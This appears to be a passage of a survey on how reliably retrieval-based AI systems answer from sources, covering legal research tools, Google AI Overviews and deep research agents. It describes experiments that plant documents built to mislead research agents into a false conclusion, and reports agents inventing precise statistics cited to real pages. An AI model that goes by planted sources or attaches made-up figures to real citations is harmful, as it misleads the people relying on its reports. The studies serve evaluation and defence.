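With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 sources to 100 adds the equivalent of about half an independent source, and no number of sources can be equivalent to more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent ones. The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide for true-or-false claims. If each source has a likelihood ratio of 3, the equivalent of 2.7 independent sources would multiply the odds by about 19, compared with 59,049 for 10 independent sources. Estimating *ρ* is the harder problem in practice, because web pages rarely include the source of copied text.

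The experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides limited evidence of how agents respond to repetition. They added up to five documents per task, all written to support the same false conclusion but apparently attributed to different institutions. For the open-source agents, the share of misled reports hardly changed after the first document, at 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, it doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off.

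The flat result does not prove that the open-source agents discounted copies, because one document may have been enough for them. Gemini's increase could mean that it treated the documents as confirming one another, or that three documents are harder to overlook than one. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to compare copies with the same number of independent documents. The researchers also could not change Gemini's web search, so they uploaded the documents as files, and a system may have good reason to trust files from its user.

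### Weighing sources by reliability

A source that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, so it should outweigh two independent sources that are each right 75% of the time (3 × 3 = 9), but not three (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). To use such weights, a system needs to know how often each source is right, but it usually has to guess from the source's name and appearance.

Models do make such guesses. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 61.0% of the open-source agents' reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents named a high-authority institution, and 46.2% did when they named a low-authority one. Format mattered more, with rates of 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. Gemini responded much more strongly to authority, with rates of 54% for high-authority institutions and 8% for low-authority ones.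 In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 replaced 84.0% of its right answers when the false claim came from a trade article and 54.3% when it came from a cautiously worded forum post. An official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade article.

These documents all supported the same false claim, and the models were judging them by a label or a layout. It is sensible to trust a forum post less than an audit report, but even the least impressive versions misled the open-source agents and GPT-5.4 in well over a third of cases.

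The simplest defence is to tell the model to verify what it finds. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to do so raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two more specific instructions, which told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised the score to 67 and 64. The researchers wrote these two knowing what the trap was, which made the test easier, but the model could evidently do the checking when it knew what to look for.

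Zhu and colleagues also tried having another agent search for evidence on each claim in the finished report and revise it. They tested their defences on DeerFlow with three models:

| Defence | Reports with the false conclusion (%), lowest and highest of three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76 |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57 |
| Second agent checks the report | 20–58 |
| Both | 15–62 |

With one model, Intern-S1-Pro, the two defences together did slightly worse (62%) than either alone (57% and 58%). The second agent searched the same material as the first, so its check was not independent. It may have found the false documents again and taken them as confirmation.

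In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove false statements before the model writes its answer. Their system breaks each document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (lighthouse, became automatic in, 1978). A language model rates how credible each statement is. The system combines that rating with relevance to the question, keeps the highest-scoring statements and links them step by step into an answer. Because it scores statements rather than whole documents, it can reject one wrong date on a mostly accurate page. It outperformed existing methods on three sets of multi-step questions with added misinformation.

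The credibility rating is the weak point, because a rating model that relies on its training can reject only statements that contradict what it learned. The soft instruction in *RAG-Stress* has the same limit. Both 1978 and 1987 are plausible years for the Estby lighthouse, so a rating model would have to judge the sources instead.

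## Legal research tools that search curated databases

Lawyers pay for databases of court decisions and statutes that professional editors collect and annotate. This editing makes the sources easier to judge and excludes pages like the Estby tourist websites. If unreliable pages were the main cause of false answers, an AI tool that searched only such a database should rarely make a mistake.

The two dominant US providers made roughly this argument when they launched their tools in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

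### The Stanford study

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on three products. Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches the corresponding Thomson Reuters collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions without documents.

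The researchers used 202 questions: 80 about general legal research, 70 about law that varies from place to place or had recently changed, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not select questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They ran the tests between March and May 2024.

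Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand. If the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "no" is incorrect. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded, because the case does not support the statement. They count both as hallucinations. A "yes" without a citation is incomplete, as is a refusal. Only a correct answer with valid citations counts as accurate. Another grader, who had not seen the first labels, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

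Under this standard, the cited case must both support the claim and be valid law in the relevant jurisdiction, so a claim that accurately restates an overruled decision fails.

| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 175 |

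GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so all three products did better than a model without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI did better largely because it gave fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told only GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably turned some refusals into wrong answers.

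Westlaw's answers were the longest, and a single error makes the whole answer a hallucination. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer with the same chance of an error per word, its rate would have been

$$1-(1-0.21)^{350/219}\approx 31\%$$

Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between 21% and 44%.

### Genuine documents and outdated law

Editors can exclude unreliable pages from a legal database, but they have to keep overruled decisions because lawyers need them to trace how the law developed. An archive of official Estby documents might likewise contain a genuine 1975 plan to automate the lighthouse in 1978, but an answer that relied on it would still be wrong.

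In an answer about vehicle searches, Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California decision that had allowed police to search a car for identity documents without a warrant, as if it were still good law. The case it cited in support, *People v. Lopez*, had overturned *Arturo D.* The citation was real and the link worked, so a lawyer would have had to read the case to notice the problem. A decision that overturns a rule has to discuss it, so it shares much of its vocabulary with decisions that applied the rule, and an embedding search can easily confuse the two.

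The right answer to a legal question can depend on the state as well as the date, because US federal appeals courts sometimes disagree. A decision with the right wording may come from a court whose rulings do not apply.

Finding relevant sources sometimes requires legal analysis. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence.

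Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool listed and assigned likely causes. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers with each cause. An answer can have more than one cause.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source did not apply, for example because another court had overruled it | 38 | 23 | 34 |
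| Error of reasoning or reading | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Model accepted a false premise | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The researchers could not see which passages the models had received, and the figures for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI cover only about 35 answers each. But the Westlaw figures suggest that better search would not have prevented most of that tool's errors. One of its answers stated that a court had recognised players' full rights to content they created in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

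The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, though the grading was also more lenient there, since a reply that no relevant sources existed counted as correct. One example was a request for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The tools still made some errors in this category. For example, when asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which Luther was the plaintiff.

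Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled decision without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and omitted any case that Westlaw's warning system had flagged. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted a lawyer but left the false statement.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. A company spokesperson objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for an unintended purpose, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. The company then granted access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the Westlaw tool hallucinated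 at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found an accuracy of about 90%, and that the study included types of question that its customers rarely or never asked. It also advises lawyers to use the tool to speed up their research, not to replace it. The objection about the questions is partly fair, because Magesh and colleagues made the test hard on purpose and acknowledge that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They say they wanted to find out whether retrieval had solved hallucinations, and that only the vendors know what customers ask. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, including some from bar exam practice tests.

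Part of the gap between 90% and 42% may come from how accuracy was defined, since the study did not count incomplete answers as accurate. But even if it had counted every answer without a hallucination, Westlaw would have reached only 67%.

In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, never perfection. That claim is true only if "hallucination" means citing a document that does not exist. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this definition, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also be free of hallucinations.

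The figures are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, and the underlying models have improved a great deal. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) still complained that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle, but that is one user's experience.

### Legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers

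In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a comparison of three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing where they came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

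Comparing the legal products with ChatGPT, which searched the open web, also gives a rough test of what a curated collection adds. ChatGPT's accuracy score was 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products scored 6 points higher on sources, which added 2.4 points to their overall score. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that required the latest information. Specialised databases therefore seem to have improved the citations more than the answers. However, the questions specified where to look, for example in federal case law, which removed one of the main difficulties of legal retrieval.

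The lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten question types. Their answers were shorter, and they may have lost points for leaving out details that the reference answers contained. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower than on the rest, though ChatGPT's did not fall.

The market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, which the rules allowed. Vendors have more reason to withdraw after a poor result, so the published scores may make legal AI look better than it is. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

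### Laws that government attorneys had missed

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer tools from both market leaders could identify which US states have a particular law, a task the companies advertise. The 1,647 yes-or-no questions were about unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a compilation that takes attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months to prepare.

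The researchers also tested their own group's system, STARA. It splits each state's code into provisions and adds the definitions and cross-references needed to understand them. After an optional keyword filter, a language model judges every remaining provision rather than only a fixed number of top results. A single question takes about 50 minutes for all fifty states, even with four tasks running at once.

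| System | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers that were right (%) | Existing laws found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval system | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| STARA, original answer key | 83 | 76 | 87 |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92 | 94 | 89 |

The table includes the last row because the answer key, a compilation by attorneys, contained errors. STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the compilation had "no". Afane and colleagues checked each case against the statutes and found 135 real laws that the attorneys had missed. For example, the compilation listed financial hardship as California's only ground for letting people keep benefits paid by mistake, but the statute contains others. Of the other 46 answers, 44 contained reasoning errors and 2 cited the wrong state. Many of the reasoning errors involved expired rules that were still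 in the code, such as an Indiana formula that applies only to claims from before July 2012.

The corrected score is not directly comparable with those of the commercial tools, because the researchers checked those tools' extra "yes" answers on only three of the 40 question types. Five of Westlaw's 47 extra "yes" answers on those three types were right. If the same share of all 596 were right, Westlaw's accuracy would rise by about 4 points but remain far below STARA's. Lexis+ AI might not gain, since the correction would also turn some of its "no" answers into mistakes.

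The commercial tools also had tighter limits. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanatory context. On a sample of 24 answers, Lexis+ AI's accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when it searched three states at a time instead of all fifty. Some of its errors may therefore result from how much the product searches for each request.

The missed laws also show a limit of checking citations. As *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues, a lawyer can look up a case that an AI tool cites, but nothing in the answer points to a case the tool left out. Finding that case means redoing the research. STARA in effect did this for the Department of Labor's attorneys, and people could confirm its findings because it cited a statute for each "yes". Nobody systematically rechecked the states where both STARA and the attorneys had found no law, so the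 true accuracy may be lower than 92%.

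## Google's AI Overviews and the pages they cite

Most people who read answers from a retrieval system see them in Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries with links that appear above the ordinary search results. According to Google, more than 2 billion people see these overviews. In 2026, two university teams checked thousands of them against the pages they cite. One team found that the cited pages supported 89% of the claims, and the other estimated 57%.

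### Google's case for the overviews

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that a customised Gemini model writes the overviews with the help of Google's long-established ranking systems. Google built the overviews "to surface information that is backed up by top web results", and argues that they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might. It also says that it applies a higher standard to health and money, and shows overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality. In another version of the text, published by the US Justice Department, Google made the stronger claim that the overviews "only" surface such information.

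Google is more cautious in its help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and recommends checking important information in more than one place.

Google explains in its current guide for website owners that the model runs related searches in addition to the user's own. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it might also search for "best herbicides for lawns". The "top web results" cited in an overview can therefore include pages that rank highly for a search the user never made, and these may not be among the results on the user's screen.

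### Trending searches

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis collected the searches trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and entered them into Google. About half of the 55,393 searches were about sport, and three quarters had at most three words. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those that began with a question word.

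A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements. An overview about the American football draft, for example, yielded separate claims about the dates, the venues and each broadcaster. The model then compared every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited, typically about eight. The table shows its verdicts on 98,020 claims:

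| Verdict | Claims (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6 | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page states |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4 | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time the pages gave only for 2025 |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4 | *Good Grief* came out in 2024, but another page has 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7 | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but a cited page describes a flyby |
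| Not mentioned | 7.0 | Coachella tickets are available on AXS, a seller that no cited page names |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with at least one cited page, and the text the researchers had retrieved did not address 7.0%. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews, and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

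The 11% figure may be too high because the researchers did not read social media and video pages, which made up 14.2% of the citations. A fact that appeared only in a YouTube video therefore counted as unsupported. The researchers calculate that the rate could be as low as 5.3% if the unread pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them. That assumption is probably too generous, because it counts claims as supported even when another cited page contradicts them. If the unread pages supported only the claims that no other cited page mentioned, the rate would be about 6.7%.

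The cited pages supported only 48% of claims in the climate category, mainly because the weather forecasts on them had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

Errors by the model could also mean that 11% is too low. Two people rechecked 100 verdicts, 20 of each kind, and overturned only two, both too favourable to the overviews. But 20 is a small sample of the "supported" verdicts, which cover 84.6% of all claims. If one in twenty of those claims lacked support, the unsupported rate would rise by about 4 percentage points.

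### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer queries. Over three days in September 2026, the Northwestern University team sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations. The median question had 31 words, and some combined several messages from one conversation. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the 3,611 questions.

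The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, which gave them 24,060 statements:

| Type of statement | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 23.8 |
| Cited, but no cited page supports it | 26.8 |
| Cited, but a page was unreadable and the others do not support it | 10.9 |
| Factual, without a citation | 20.8 |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8 |

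HallOumi, a small open model for comparing AI-written text with sources, classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements in the first two rows as supported by the cited pages. One overview, for example, advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, although none of the cited pages included that instruction.

HallOumi was stricter than people. On a sample of 100 statements, it recognised 76.1% of those that human coders considered supported and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report

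$$0.761\,p+(1-0.909)(1-p)=0.471$$

which gives *p* ≈ 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

HealthBench also includes a list of criteria from physicians for each question. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these criteria. They earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% on the accuracy criteria and 21.6% on completeness.

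Even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points were for missing content, so these scores do not mean that most of the statements were false. The physicians had written the criteria for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than overviews. More seriously, of the 2,065 overviews for which the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim. The overviews did better in emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

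### Why the support rates differ

The two teams asked different questions, but they also defined support differently:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single fact | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Advice to the user | Excluded | Included |
| Pages that can provide support | Any page the overview cites | Only pages attached to that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
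| Supported (%) | 89.0 | 56.7 (47.1 before correction) |

The subject alone does not explain the gap. Health had the highest support rate of any category in the Washington University sample, at 94.8%, though the category included only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but difficulty made little difference in their data. HallOumi's rate was 49.9% for single questions of up to 44 words, compared with 47.1% overall, and it fell from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

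However, even a short HealthBench question may call for advice. Xu and colleagues told their model to leave advice out, so their count would not have included the instruction to keep the child awake.

Larger units are also more likely to contain an error. If each fact has an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a sentence with three facts has about a 70% chance of being fully supported (0.89³), and one with five facts has a 56% chance. The real effect is probably smaller because errors cluster. With 13 independent claims per overview, only 22% of overviews would be fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found 41.9%. Agnoli and colleagues also accepted a paragraph if at least half of its factual sentences passed, which partly offsets the effect.

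The choice of which pages to check a sentence against may matter more. Suppose an overview cites eight pages, and a sentence links to the second although only the fifth supports it. Xu and colleagues would count the sentence as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The stricter rule better reflects what readers find when they click the link beside a sentence, while the looser one is better for detecting facts the model added that are in none of the cited pages.

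The checkers account for some of the gap, since correcting HallOumi's errors added almost 10 points. Differences in how the studies handled unreadable pages don't help explain it, and consistent treatment might have widened it. Xu and colleagues counted claims against an overview even when a page they had not read might have supported them, which lowered their support rate. Agnoli and colleagues kept any statement that a readable page supported but excluded statements the readable pages did not support if another page was unreadable, which probably raised their rate slightly.

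Google also changed the product between the two audits. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported in May 2026 that the company would place more links near the text they support. This could have changed which page Google cited for each statement, but no one has measured the effect.

Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same saved overviews to find out how much each difference contributes. Repeating the searches would not be enough, because the overviews change. When Xu and colleagues ran the same search on different days and got an overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. On average, about 16% of the pages cited in either overview were cited in both.

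### Opposite findings about the sources

Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in the overviews were more credible than those in the rest of the first page of results. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, on which Reuters gets 1.0 and Facebook gets 0.407. The overviews' sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first-page results.

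Much of this advantage seems to come from citing less social media. User-generated content, mostly from social and video platforms, made up 14.2% of the overviews' citations but 41.4% of the first-page results. The advantage was statistically significant in 16 of 19 subject categories. However, it shrank to less than 0.01 when the researchers limited the comparison to sites covered by either of two other reliability measures. One of those measures, based on links between news sites, showed no significant difference.

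From the start, Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the top five results, and they excluded videos and threads from Reddit and Quora. These choices removed many of the pages that had made the ordinary results look worse in the other audit. They also scored individual pages instead of whole websites, using six yes-or-no criteria from two established checklists for health information. The criteria included whether a page named a qualified author, disclosed its funding or other interests, and showed a date.

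The overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of the six criteria. The largest difference was in authority, where the overviews' sources averaged 0.59 and the top five averaged 0.64. The Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service appeared less often in the overviews than in the ordinary results, and commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline appeared more often. Both findings can be correct, because the overviews' sources can be better than a page full of social media links and still slightly worse than the top five results for a health question.

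The citations only partly match Google's phrase "top web results". For the health questions, the overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results. In the Washington University audit, 29.8% of the cited websites were not on the first page of results. Those citations scored slightly higher for credibility than the rest (0.758 against 0.724), and many of them could have come from the related searches that Google describes.

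Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a cited source was largely independent of how well it supported the AI Overview's claims. This is plausible because even a Reuters article cannot support a sentence about something it doesn't mention.

### Support without accuracy

Overviews with more supported statements did not score higher on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness, although Agnoli and colleagues had expected them to. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.05), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was also 0.01 for accuracy alone. Overviews that cited no pages earned an average of 40.4% of the points on these criteria, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

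Errors in the automated grading could hide a real relationship. HallOumi agreed with people on 81% of statements, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians only about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Random errors in either grader pull a correlation towards zero. If each grader's errors halved it, for example, the measured 0.01 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.04, and the upper end of the interval would correspond to 0.20, which is still weak. For the shorter questions, which are more like ordinary searches, the measured correlation was 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12. The same assumption gives a true correlation of 0.24 and an upper limit of 0.48, so a moderate relationship is possible for these questions.

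The physicians' accuracy score also differs from the share of true statements. Most points were lost for omissions, so an overview could contain only true, well-supported statements and still score badly. Conversely, a true statement counted as unsupported if its link led to the wrong page. A weak correlation is therefore less surprising.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages, or the system may add citations after writing the text. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show that retrieval is useless, because the researchers did not test Gemini without search. The results suggest that a person can't use the share of supported statements to judge whether an overview meets the physicians' standard.

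An analysis for *The New York Times* found that the accuracy of AI Overviews and the support from their links can move in opposite directions. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the newspaper's article, describes how the startup Oumi, which developed HallOumi, ran 4,326 searches based on the SimpleQA benchmark in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer Gemini model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of accurate answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both accurate and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

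One of the article's examples closely resembles the Estby lighthouse case. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but a Jamaican newspaper had reported the opening in May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that contained both years. The claim would be unsupported under Xu and colleagues' rules because of the contradiction on the Wikipedia page, but supported under Agnoli and colleagues' rules, which require only a single passage with 1987 on an attached page.

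A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that Oumi's study "has serious holes" because the benchmark contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. If about 3% of the reference answers are wrong, those errors could account for up to a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked as inaccurate in February. But Oumi used the same benchmark both times, so the errors are unlikely to explain why support fell.

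Google does not appear to have replied publicly to either university audit. Its objection about unrealistic searches would partly apply to the long HealthBench questions, but much less to the trending searches, which came from Google's own data. In October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. In November, Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a page for website owners on how it chooses links and checks their accuracy. Both came after the two teams had collected their data.

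## Deep research agents that consult dozens of pages

An AI Overview typically cites about eight pages. A deep research agent searches in many rounds, and its report can contain more than a hundred statements. More searching could make the report more reliable, because the agent has more chances to find good sources and compare them. But the content of each page also passes through more steps before it reaches the reader, and a claim can change or lose its citation at any step.

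In one 2026 experiment, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell steeply as two models were allowed to search more. On questions with a single short answer, however, accuracy rises steeply with more searching.

### From a question to a report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's work to three actions. A search returns a ranked list of titles, web addresses and short extracts. A fetch returns the text of one page. After each result, the model chooses whether to search again, fetch a page or write its answer from what it has collected. An agent researching the Estby lighthouse could notice that the pages it has fetched give different dates and then search for the harbour authority's annual report.

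Deep research agents can take many steps to answer a question. MiroThinker, an open model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 47 steps per question on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. Websites blocked the agent on about 8% of those steps.

Full pages soon take up a lot of the context window, so many systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own instructions and input. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies the three systems that held the top places on a public ranking of open-source research agents in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers condense the pages that a search engine finds, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that drafts an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes one chapter at a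 time.

AI-Q's orchestrator works from the researchers' notes, so it cites pages that it has not read itself.

### Where a claim loses its source

Comparing a finished sentence with the page it cites can reveal an error but not which agent made it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compared each agent's sentences with the input that agent had received. They distinguished four kinds of error, which could look like this in a report on Estby:

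| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give 1987, and the report adds that three keepers lost their jobs |
| Reliance on uncited input | A note gives 1987 without a source, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | A note cites the harbour authority for 1987, and the report gives the year without a citation |
| Insufficient citations | A sentence combines the year with the tower's height but cites only the page with the height |

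Unless the agents hallucinated the statement, it may well be true, and they may even have found the right page, but the reader cannot trace the statement to that page.

The researchers used 20 research tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each. The table shows the percentage of outputs with an error:

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
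| Summary of one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summary of all pages from a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The agents made few errors when condensing a single page and many more when combining several. Some of the difference is due to the models. AI-Q uses a small open model for its researchers and a stronger one for its orchestrator, while TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout.

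The cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. If AI-Q's errors had multiplied from the summaries to the notes to the report, only about 8% of its claims would have survived intact (0.380 × 0.292 × 0.691). The orchestrator probably leaves out many of the faulty notes, and the researchers also work from the more reliable extracts.

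Hirsch and colleagues then traced the errors in the finished reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, and about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, while the rest were citation problems. The orchestrator's share is probably overstated, because the tracing starts from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher drops a citation and the orchestrator then uses the uncited note, the error counts as the orchestrator's. The automated judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

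The other two systems failed in different ways. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal numbers of the reporter's notes instead of web pages, so readers had no source to open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise but invented statistic cited to a real source that did not contain it.

Two simple repairs to AI-Q, tested on 50 tasks, each raised the share of supported sentences from about 64.5% to almost 70%. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher agents' notes. The other told it not to use information without a citation. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be chance. Among the citations present, the share that fitted their sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

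Another approach is to let an agent go back to its earlier material. For programming, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows instead of relying on a single, repeatedly compressed summary. A research agent with this ability could reopen a page before citing it, but OpenAI's announcement includes no test of citations.

Errors can also begin before the agent has read anything. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations, and traced failures to flawed plans as well as faulty summaries. Yu and colleagues found that a system called Open Deep Research, running GPT-5, drifted from the original task in 51 of 100 reports and added unsupported content in 25. Step-DeepResearch, which ran a different model, drifted in 7 and added unsupported content in 80. A fix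 for one system may therefore do little for another.

### Three checks on fourteen models

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, looked only at the citations that a report does contain. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, had agents with 14 different models write reports on questions from two public benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences and matched them with their links. Each pair then went through three checks:

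- Does the link open?
- Is the page on the same subject as the sentence? A language model judges this from the first 5,000 characters of the page.
- Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? A language model judges this too, and a claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain.

The paper calls the last check "factual accuracy", but it measures whether the cited sources support the claims. All results in the table are percentages. "Cited report" is the share of questions for which the model produced valid citations.

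| Model | Cited report | Link opens | Same subject | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
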